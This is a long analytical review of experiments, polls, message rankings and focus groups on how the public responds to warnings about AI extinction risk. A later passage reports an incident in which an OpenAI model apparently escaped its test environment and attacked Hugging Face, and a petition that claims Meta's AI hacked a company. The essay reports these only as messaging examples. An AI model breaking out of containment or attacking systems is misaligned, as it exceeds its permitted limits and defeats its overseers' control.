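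Price's argument is about what deserves attention, so it can't show whether reading about extinction makes people lose interest in present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that in 2024 in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, another saw five about present harms, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

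Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table compares people who saw the extinction headlines with the control group. P is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The last column adjusts P for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, enough for a few results to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

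| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
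| | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The effect was 0.25 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. It appeared both times the researchers used that scale, but the result on the ten-point scale was not statistically significant after the adjustment. The effect is harder to interpret because the question asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone may think AI is capable of causing a problem without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after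 the first experiment, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, the rows about those harms would contain negative numbers. Only one does, from Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment, in which the headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points, with an adjusted P value that just missed the threshold for significance. That result alone would have given the critics some support, but the third experiment found a small and uncertain change in the other direction. Its margin of error was about 0.3 points either way, so it counts against a fall as large as 0.42 but can't rule out one of about 0.1. The remaining rows all lean towards more concern about present harms, mostly too weakly to rely on.

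Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, and their data support this for the public's level of concern. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Similarly, respondents in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* ranked existential risk last among the themes they saw, although reading about a low-ranked theme can still change people's views.

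However, this finding rests on ratings that participants gave to each danger separately, so they could rate every danger highly. Distraction is more likely to show up when people have to choose between issues, as legislatures do when deciding what to debate. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) shows how much the difference between rating and ranking can matter. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from any cause should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another American sample ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

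The experiments also don't test the claim about institutions. Von der Leyen's speech, which paired a warning about extinction with praise for voluntary rules, is the kind of event that worries the critics, and such events could happen even if no voter became less concerned about bias. To test the claim, researchers would have to track hearings, budgets and news coverage.

### Fear, hope and support for policies

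Advocates also have to choose a tone. Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it escaped control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

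The fear article raised risk perception most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 to 7, 2% of the control group gave existential risk from AI the maximum rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article (about 6 people and about 27, if the groups were equal in size). The proportion of the fear article's readers who gave the minimum rating was a third of that in the control group. Readers found the fear article less credible, which reduced its effect.

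Johanna also asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was higher in all three reading groups than in the control group. The hope article had the highest average, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. The data therefore do not establish the claim, in an automatic summary on the EA Forum, that hope "creates greater support" for regulation. Within the sample, people who felt more fear, found the article credible or expected regulation to work were more likely to support the agency.

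The fear article had the largest effect on support for the other policy, a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was higher among women, older people and those who felt more fear, and lower among those who felt more hope. An organisation that wants a regulator could therefore perhaps use any of the three tones, but one that wants a pause may lose support by being reassuring. Readers who have just learned that experts are making progress plausibly see less reason for a pause.

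The role of perceived effectiveness fits the older finding that fear works better in health warnings when people also see a remedy. But the experiment is only indirect evidence for that role, because Johanna randomly assigned the articles, not the feelings or opinions that followed. People who already trusted government may have found both the article and the agency more convincing. If so, their belief that regulation works need not have caused their support. A more direct test would give everyone the same warning and then tell only half of them about a regulator that had worked.

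Johanna also asked whether people intended to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. The fear and hope articles both raised these intentions slightly compared with the control group. People who felt more fear or more hope also tended to have stronger intentions, but nobody checked whether the conversations took place.

Johanna, the study's author, says this first experiment, done over one summer, tested too many things without solid hypotheses, and that choosing among statistical methods led to "a bit of a mess". In the comments, Otto of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that there was only one article for each emotion, so a difference between the fear and hope articles could come from some other feature of the text, such as a vivid example. To rule this out, researchers would need several articles for each emotion and therefore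 a bigger sample. Some groups can afford such samples. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three randomised surveys with 7,867 American adults, but their messages dealt with bias in AI, not extinction.

### Measuring a belief as a probability

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gives several reasons to doubt that most people's probability estimates are as precise as they seem, even though a probability looks more exact than a rating such as 5 out of 7. If one person puts the chance of extinction at 2% and another at 20%, their views may not differ by a factor of ten.

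AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, said what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. AI Impacts describes the survey as a "small and scrappy poll" done without careful analysis or error checking.

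In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their risk estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who became less worried still said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on the whole. AI Impacts now thinks the counterarguments explain the difference. They probably do, but participants were not randomly assigned to rounds, and the first round was very small.

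In the main round, which included no counterarguments, about 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer twice. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. In a group of 500, roughly 100 people would have moved up and 75 down. If those 175 people had each chosen a direction by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in fifteen. The arguments may well have had a small effect, but the evidence for it is weak.

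One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts presented it as another argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising readers' estimates, yet readers rated it the third most compelling. Average ratings for all eleven arguments fell between 2 and 3. Some readers may have been polite, or may have rated whether the text sounded true instead of whether it supported the conclusion. Either way, a campaign that asks a test audience how convincing its message is may learn little about whether the message changed anyone's views.

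The most successful arguments described familiar human problems getting out of hand, such as people using AI to build catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent did less well. The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is surprising because advocates often rely on it. There were only about 45 people per argument, so this ranking could easily be due to chance. A reader of the post suggested another explanation for the expert argument's result. Participants were told that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, for example 5%, but the median participant had started at 11%, so anyone who moved towards the experts' number from there would have become less worried.

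Psychologists use the term anchoring for this pull towards a number someone has just seen. If anchoring explains the result, quoting a 5% estimate would alarm people who had never thought about extinction and reassure people who already feared it. Researchers could test this by quoting 5% to some readers, 20% to others and no number to the rest.

The answer format also mattered. Participants typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything, possibly because buttons marked "below 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. Those with sliders changed their answers more often, in both directions. AI Impacts suspects that many of them had not changed their minds but failed to set the slider to the same position twice.

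A survey attached to a forecasting tournament found a far larger effect of this sort. The median college graduate put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. When researchers later gave people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked them to answer in odds, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Either the examples or the switch to odds could have caused the drop. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute that ran the tournament wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought that experts, who had mostly considered the question before, would be less susceptible.

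If the wording of a question can change people's answers by a factor of nearly a million, most people probably have no fixed estimate and form one when asked, using whatever hints the question provides. An experiment can still show the direction of a message's effect, because both groups get the same question. But the size of the effect in percentage points depends on the question's format, so studies that use different formats are hard to compare. The mean can also move because a few people with very high estimates changed their minds, even if the typical reader's estimate stayed the same. In the AI Impacts survey, for example, the mean estimate was 24% and the median 11%, which indicates that a minority gave very high answers.

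Researchers can reduce these problems by asking everyone in the same format, reporting medians as well as means, and including an irrelevant argument like the one about music. They can also ask about something other than probability, such as what people would give up to reduce the danger.

### When beliefs move and priorities stay put

In experiments by Coleman and colleagues, the median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. The median participant said the chance would have to be 30% before extinction deserved to be society's top priority. The experiments are not about AI in particular, but they bear on any campaign that hopes to win support by raising people's estimates of the risk.

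The reader who proposed the anchoring explanation also doubted that people could really believe in an 11% chance of extinction, because the world would look different if they did. But Coleman and colleagues' result suggests that people may mean what they say and still think the risk would have to be much higher than 11% to justify putting extinction first.

If people gave extinction risk low priority only because their estimate of it was below their threshold for action, advocates would only have to raise the estimate or lower the threshold. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the threshold in a preregistered experiment with 1,000 Americans. Before the question about extinction, half of the participants read about a danger that might kill everyone in a city of one million and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This was meant to make them notice how much worse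 extinction would be. The median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%, and the share of people whose threshold was higher than their own estimate of the risk fell from 75% to 63%.

Reading about AI risk hardly changed participants' priorities. They weighed extinction against five current issues, including healthcare and education, on a scale from −3 to +3, with positive numbers favouring work on extinction. The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the treatment group, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. The experiment was large enough that an effect above about 0.2 standard deviations is unlikely. In a further study, a 10–15 minute course on how to weigh a risk's probability against its stakes also did not change priorities. People's priorities seem to depend little on the probabilities they report.

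Even here, the question format affects the results. On the −3 to +3 scale, the control group leaned slightly towards preventing extinction, whereas the people who ranked eight issues put it below four of the same five. A campaigner could cite the same paper to claim either that the public cares about extinction or that it doesn't.

In one sample, 92% of participants said that humanity could do something to make extinction at least slightly less likely. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 whether different groups could meaningfully reduce the risk, people gave governments an average of 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0. This suggests that people would find a message about what a government could do more believable than one about their own power, although an organisation that needs letters and volunteers would have to show them how their actions could influence government.

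*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment with a more practical outcome, in which 482 of 993 respondents received information about the risk that AI tools erode children's quantitative skills. Both groups initially thought that AI improved those skills. The informed group came to believe that unrestricted use would harm those skills in the long run, and its beliefs ended up 0.43 standard deviations away from the control group's, a big difference for a survey experiment. The informed group's demand for AI tools stayed almost exactly the same, but its support for collective restrictions rose.

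This is not necessarily inconsistent, because a parent who gives up a tool alone may fear that other children will get ahead, but would be glad if everyone gave it up together. AI companies describe their own position in similar terms, and Grace's game of two countries has the same structure when the chance of disaster is in the middle range. The finding suggests that outreach can increase support for a law without changing what people do privately. Measuring only private behaviour would have made the information look like a failure, while measuring only beliefs would have missed that families were as keen on the tools as before.

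### After the survey, and against an opponent

A campaign's effect needs to last until people vote or a bill comes up. None of the experiments on AI warnings described here included a follow-up survey weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the added worry lasted. Follow-up studies need more participants because effects usually fade. If an effect shrinks by half, researchers need four times as many people to detect it. If a third of participants also fail to return, researchers need to start with six times as many. A second survey would also help reduce demand effects, though.

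Someone who sees a warning every week may become more worried than they would after a single reading, or may stop paying attention. Hou and colleagues suggest that effects may build up gradually, which an experiment with a single session cannot detect.

Researchers can't easily observe action in an online survey, but they can measure small actions. Hoes and Gilardi's outcomes included signing a petition for responsible AI development, which demands more than agreeing with a statement but much less than phoning a senator. Researchers could also offer participants a real choice, such as giving part of their payment to a group that campaigns on AI, and vary how much time or money it takes. This would show whether a message that makes people more worried also makes them willing to give something up.

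Most participants in these experiments heard from only one side. Outside a survey, someone who reads about extinction may also see an advertisement for a chatbot, or an article calling the fear a marketing trick. Bingaman and colleagues included a group who read both the warning and the optimistic sentence. This group's average support for AI was 2.55, not significantly different from the average for either sentence alone. Because each sentence had so little effect by itself, the experiment could hardly have shown whether they cancel each other out.

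In the first round of the AI Impacts survey, readers' risk estimates fell after they saw both the argument and the objections to it, which suggests that objections could more than cancel a warning's effect. A commenter proposed following each objection with a reply. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning readers to see nothing, a warning alone, a warning with an objection, or a warning with an objection and a reply. If people who read the warning and objection without a reply ended up less worried than those who read nothing, advocates would have reason to avoid debates they were not prepared to win. If people who also read the reply were still more worried than those who read nothing a month later, advocates would have reason to raise the objections themselves.

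## Message rankings and focus groups: which themes people find most persuasive

Pollsters and marketing firms help campaigns choose between possible messages by having people rank them or by watching a small group react to them. These studies are quick and fairly cheap, and campaigners use the results. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post by someone with ten years' experience in climate work, treats one such ranking as "a first read on what lands".

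### How maximum difference scaling works

When people rate messages from 1 to 10, many give nearly everything a 7 or 8. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, makes them choose between messages instead. Each person sees a few messages from a longer list, picks the most and least compelling, and then repeats this with another set.

Suppose a set contains four messages, about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and someone picks jobs as most compelling and extinction as least. Those two choices rank five of the six possible pairs. Jobs ranks above the other three, and children and weapons both rank above extinction. The order of children and weapons is still unknown, but the person's choices in a later set may show it.

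A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Here are invented results for 100 people who each saw this set once:

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 15 | +0.25 |
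| Children | 30 | 20 | +0.10 |
| Weapons | 20 | 25 | −0.05 |
| Extinction | 10 | 40 | −0.30 |

These scores add up to zero because everyone who picks a most compelling message also picks a least compelling one. They only rank the four messages against each other, so a message with a negative score doesn't necessarily put people off, and even the top message may be unpersuasive. The average can also hide a divided audience. Ten of the 100 people here found the extinction message the most compelling, and a campaign that depends on a few committed volunteers might care more about those ten than about the 40 who liked it least.

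### Jobs first, extinction last

The ranking that the climate communicator relied on comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a joint project of the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They aimed to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online, and weighted the results by age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They tested 18 messages of similar length that they had written, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages, so each message was shown about 3,500 times in total.

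Messages about jobs ranked highest and those about existential risk ranked lowest. The three messages about children also did very well, with similar scores, so their success did not depend on the wording of any one message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while people tended to pick those about inequality and mental health as least persuasive.

Trippenbach and co-authors conclude that people respond to harms that feel concrete and immediate. Their own ranking only partly supports this, because inequality and mental health, which are present-day problems, scored lower than weapons that could kill millions. Trippenbach and co-authors suspect that worries about global security raised the score for weapons. But arguments about people using AI to build catastrophic tools also did comparatively well in the AI Impacts survey, so the public may find a catastrophe more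 believable when a person causes it.

The mental health theme's low average came largely from one sentence, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that sentence, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. The extinction result likewise rests on three sentences, and surveying 1,063 people doesn't make those sentences more representative of all the ways to describe the danger.

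Preferences also varied by age. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, those aged 25 to 34 to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to the oldest respondents and to Trump voters. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

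### Which audiences to approach

Trippenbach and co-authors also recommend particular audiences, based on Seismic's separate June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the UK, France, Germany and Poland). For each of 15 pairs of opposing statements, respondents marked where their own views fell between the two. Seismic combined correlated answers into a few broad scales, then used a clustering program to sort people with similar positions on those scales into 20 segments. Seismic picked out five segments whose members worried about AI or thought it threatened their jobs, and who were also more likely than average to take civic action.

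Two of the five segments seemed most promising. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are mostly mid-level office workers who use AI eagerly and go to protests much more often than average. They are twice as likely as other people to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are somewhat older and richer, vote and sign petitions, and worry about climate change. They are the most likely of all the segments to say there is too little regulation of AI (60%).

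Seismic chose these segments based on their worries and habits, not on how they responded to a message. A message about jobs seems a sensible guess for the first group but a worse one for the World Guardians, who feel their own jobs are fairly safe and already see existential risk from AI as one of the dangers facing society. The World Guardians, the larger of the two recommended audiences, may therefore be an exception to the advice against talking about extinction.

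The segments also depend partly on the method, and a different set of questions would probably produce different groups. *UK Compass*, a study of British attitudes, instead divides the public into six "mindsets" and reports that these predict people's response to messages more reliably than any single demographic trait. Both schemes may still be useful for planning a campaign.

### The dispute over extinction and everyday harms

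A British trial supports the low ranking of extinction but not the high ranking of jobs. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur, reports the scores on an index that runs up to 100. Environmental damage scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

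Seismic's six themes did not include environmental damage, so the American ranking could not have shown its appeal. Its top placing is also awkward for people who worry about AGI, because a data centre that stops wasting water can still be used to train a dangerous system.

The index also does not measure the absolute effect of each text. Suppose it is proportional to the number of extra people who act. If the environmental text moved 20 people in 100 to act, the extinction text moved about three in 100, which would be worthwhile for a cheap campaign. If the environmental text moved only four in 100, the extinction text moved about one in 200.

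*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* supports the trial with a real-world comparison. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. However, signing a petition is easier than joining a march, and the townspeople had a local project they could block, whereas attending the London protest could not stop AGI. The difference could therefore come from whether people had a practical way to act rather than from the theme, as research on health warnings would suggest.

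Defenders of plain speech about extinction also argue that neither unemployment nor electricity bills would justify the worldwide halt that MIRI wants. If only a drastic measure will work, a popular message that leads to a mild one has failed. Message rankings cannot settle this argument, because it depends on which measures would work. If testing and reporting rules would reduce the danger substantially, a campaign has good reason to start with whatever message gets those rules passed.

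The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm, whether near or distant, and to explain how people can design AI to serve the public. This could help with despair, but the advice comes from research on issues such as bias. It would need testing on AGI, which nobody yet knows how to design safely.

### Whether worry about jobs leads to rules on AGI

Trippenbach and co-authors describe how everyday concerns could lead to rules against catastrophe. In their account, parents, workers and other groups would each press politicians about a different problem, and politicians would respond with general rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Those rules, and the agencies that enforce them, would then also guard against loss of control. Trippenbach and co-authors call the groups'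 pressure "policy demand" and compare it to how air quality, wildlife and energy security merged into a single environmental agenda.

They admit that such a campaign could stop at token measures, such as age limits for chatbots. Yet they also say it is necessary to start from everyday harms, which is a stronger claim than their ranking can support.

The ranking had no control group because everyone saw messages, so nobody knows whether the jobs messages would produce many more letters to Congress than silence would. Campaigners who plan to send a message anyway could fairly say they only need to know which one is best. They can use the ranking for that if the messages people prefer also have the largest effect.

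A trial on another subject suggests that the message that most improves attitudes may not be the one that gets people to act. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, gave about 3,500 British adults either one of five texts about protest rights or an unrelated text. All five improved attitudes, and three made people say they were more willing to act. Only the text describing protests that had worked changed what people did, raising the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP by 2 percentage points. A different text, about corporate power, had improved attitudes most.

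The ranking also measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed their minds, and the music decoy in the AI Impacts survey showed that the two can differ. The best defence of Seismic's method is that most people are already concerned about AI, so a campaign only needs to get them to act. Climate research supports the idea that relatable messages can do this. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people, and those that stressed social relevance did most to motivate people to share news articles. Sharing an article takes little effort, though, and Seismic asked people to predict their own behaviour, which they often do badly.

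Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. If that is typical, the top-ranked message could lead people to retrain instead of contacting their representative. A jobs campaign would have to explain why the problem needs a law, and the ranking does not show whether people would accept that explanation.

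Even if they did, the law they wanted might have nothing to do with AGI. In March 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans how the government should protect people from losing their jobs to AI (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 2026). 54% wanted it to create well-paid jobs, and 17% wanted it to pay people an income. To fund a programme for workers, 49% preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI. Safety testing was not among the options, so people may well support it too. But a politician could satisfy these voters without making any AI system safer.

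The strongest reply is that support for safety rules already exists. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which 78% preferred mandatory standards for the most advanced AI and 8% preferred no regulation. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, respondents were told that the standards would address extreme risks such as AI evading human control. If voters already want such rules but care more about other things, a jobs campaign only has to make AI an issue that decides elections, without persuading anyone that AI could escape control. Lawmakers will then find that safety rules are popular.

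This is plausible, but it depends on lawmakers choosing safety rules over a jobs programme or a tax. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends the same strategy and concedes that its least proven claim is that rules for everyday harms overlap with rules for frontier AI. Campaigners could make the overlap more likely by asking for a specific safety rule from the start and explaining how it would also help workers or children, instead of hoping that public anger will lead to such a rule.

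They would also have to keep the issue from becoming partisan. Blue Rose Research pooled survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Its example promises guaranteed work, healthcare and housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires.

An experiment could test the route directly by randomly assigning people to see a message about jobs, a message about loss of control, or no message, and then asking them to divide a fixed number of points among retraining, an AI tax and safety tests. If the jobs message led people to give more points only to retraining and the tax, Trippenbach and co-authors would have to rely entirely on politicians to make the connection.

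### Reactions to a script, moment by moment

Rankings compare short messages, but a speech or film has to lead people through an argument. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences gained or lost their support. A moderator then asks them why. The message-testing firm Engagious describes its approach similarly in *We solve messaging challenges*.

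Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of such groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women heard a script in favour of safety rules. Engagious did not publish the number of participants, their dial scores or the name of the client who paid for the work. The client's identity matters because firms like this usually help clients sharpen a case they already want to make.

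Engagious recommends a script in four stages. It begins with present harms, including lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy. Next come emerging problems, with a real incident as the example. Then the script turns to future dangers: people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using it to control others, and AI threatening humanity by itself. It ends with six remedies:

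- government tests of AI systems, run by the Department of Energy;
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents;
- a switch to turn AI off in a crisis;
- tighter export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- more say for citizens over data centres.

This sequence is a compromise between the two sides of the dispute, because it opens with everyday harms but still tells people about the threat to humanity. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which suggests that including extinction probably does little to weaken concern about everyday harms. Engagious reports that the sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies. However, it chose the basic order before the research began and describes no group that heard the stages in a different order. The results therefore suggest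 that this order can work, but they do not show whether it works better than starting with extinction.

The participants' objections may be more useful than their approval. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that America would restrain itself while China did not, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. In the first round, the claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly because users did not think it was happening to them. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

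Participants also heard an opposing script that promised huge gains in health, food production and the economy. They did not believe many of these promises and rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious calls many of the script's arguments weak, so a well-funded opponent could probably write a more persuasive script.

### Warnings from company leaders

The first script tried to make future dangers believable by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI. Engagious found that liberals thought this fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

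When someone who sells AI warns about it, listeners may hear an admission against the seller's own interest or an advertisement for the product's power. Those who dislike the speaker may be more inclined to hear an advertisement. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that the public dislikes AI companies and their leaders and thinks they have too much influence on politicians. This dislike can't fully explain the difference between liberals and conservatives unless conservatives distrust the companies and their leaders more. The argument from expert opinion also came last in the AI Impacts survey, so appeals to authority may be weak on this subject whoever the authority is.

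*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a survey that asked American voters whether they agreed with quotations from five public figures. Voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV, at 60%, followed by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, at 44%, and least with the investor Marc Andreessen. The quotations made different claims, so these results don't show whether the Pope is a more persuasive messenger than the others. He had said that builders of AI should cultivate moral discernment, which few people would dispute, while Hawley had said that AI works against the working man and undermines America. To measure the effect of the speaker, researchers would have to attribute the same sentence to different people.

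### What a real incident changes

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July 2026. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of this incident.

Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible scaremongering, and many were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident, although OpenAI had disclosed it at least three weeks earlier, so incidents apparently help campaigners only if someone tells people about them.

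The effect may be smaller than it looked, because Engagious also dropped the unpopular messengers, replaced the claim about people getting dumber, and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, which might have made the danger easier to picture even without the incident. People in a group also hear each other's reactions, so one horrified participant can influence the rest. To isolate the incident's effect, researchers would have to give two large random groups the same script, with the incident included for only one of them.

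Some independent evidence suggests that real events matter. Trippenbach and co-authors looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through open letters and an international summit on AI safety, then rose in August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. They explain this by the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. They warn that searches are volatile and don't predict lasting action.

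If this explanation is right, extinction's low ranking may already be out of date. Seismic tested its messages in October 2025, nine months before the OpenAI incident, when there were fewer real examples to cite. Repeating the test with the incident added to one of the extinction messages would show whether the theme was weak or just lacked an example.

National polling shows no sign that the incident has changed conservatives' minds in general. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among conservatives was 45% in 2023 and 44% in its latest figures, published after the incident, while concern among liberals rose from 42% to 61%. This doesn't contradict the strong reaction Engagious found in a few focus groups, since most people may not have heard about the incident.

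Listeners can also draw a narrower conclusion from an incident than the speaker intends. The immediate damage to Hugging Face was limited, and a listener could reasonably decide that companies only need more secure test environments. Someone who wants a treaty or a pause still has to explain why a more capable system would be harder to contain.

Campaigners have adopted the approach anyway. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), an August petition, makes its case with another incident, in which it says Meta's AI hacked a real company. It combines the incident with anger at billionaires and warnings from people who build AI, and asks the EU to work towards a temporary pause on dangerous AI systems. WeMove Europe could test which of these three appeals persuades people by showing visitors different opening paragraphs at random and comparing the number of signatures.

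## Talks, media items and campaigns measured before and after

Several campaigners have surveyed audiences before and after a talk or video to see whether it worked, and most of the audiences were more worried afterwards. None of these studies had a control group, though, and the largest campaigns have published even weaker evidence, mostly sales figures and view counts.

### An evening at Harvard

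On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares summarised the book's argument in 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

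Attendees at a public event could fill in the same anonymous survey before and after it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched both sets of answers for 89 people. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. With each range counted as its midpoint, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, a move of only one range.

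Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer twice, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Higher | Same | Lower | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

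One attendee, who had heard nothing before, also moved up. None of the ten self-described experts did, but this means little. Even if they were as likely to move up as the people who had heard "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of them would.

Kestin and Soares calculate that a split of 29 to 6 is 3,734 times as likely under a real upward tendency as under a coin toss. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the split, but other explanations are possible.

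The audience was unusually concerned about AI before Soares spoke. Of the 89 people, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys with the same wording. Even the newcomers arrived with estimates of around 50%, similar to the rest of the audience, while the median American in the AI Impacts survey started at 11%, though that survey worded the question differently. The 60% of newcomers who raised their estimates therefore knew little about the arguments but already took the danger seriously, and it would be a mistake to expect the same share of uninformed people elsewhere to raise theirs.

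The survey also asked about prior familiarity only at the end. Someone who found the discussion eye-opening may have decided they had known only "a little" before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

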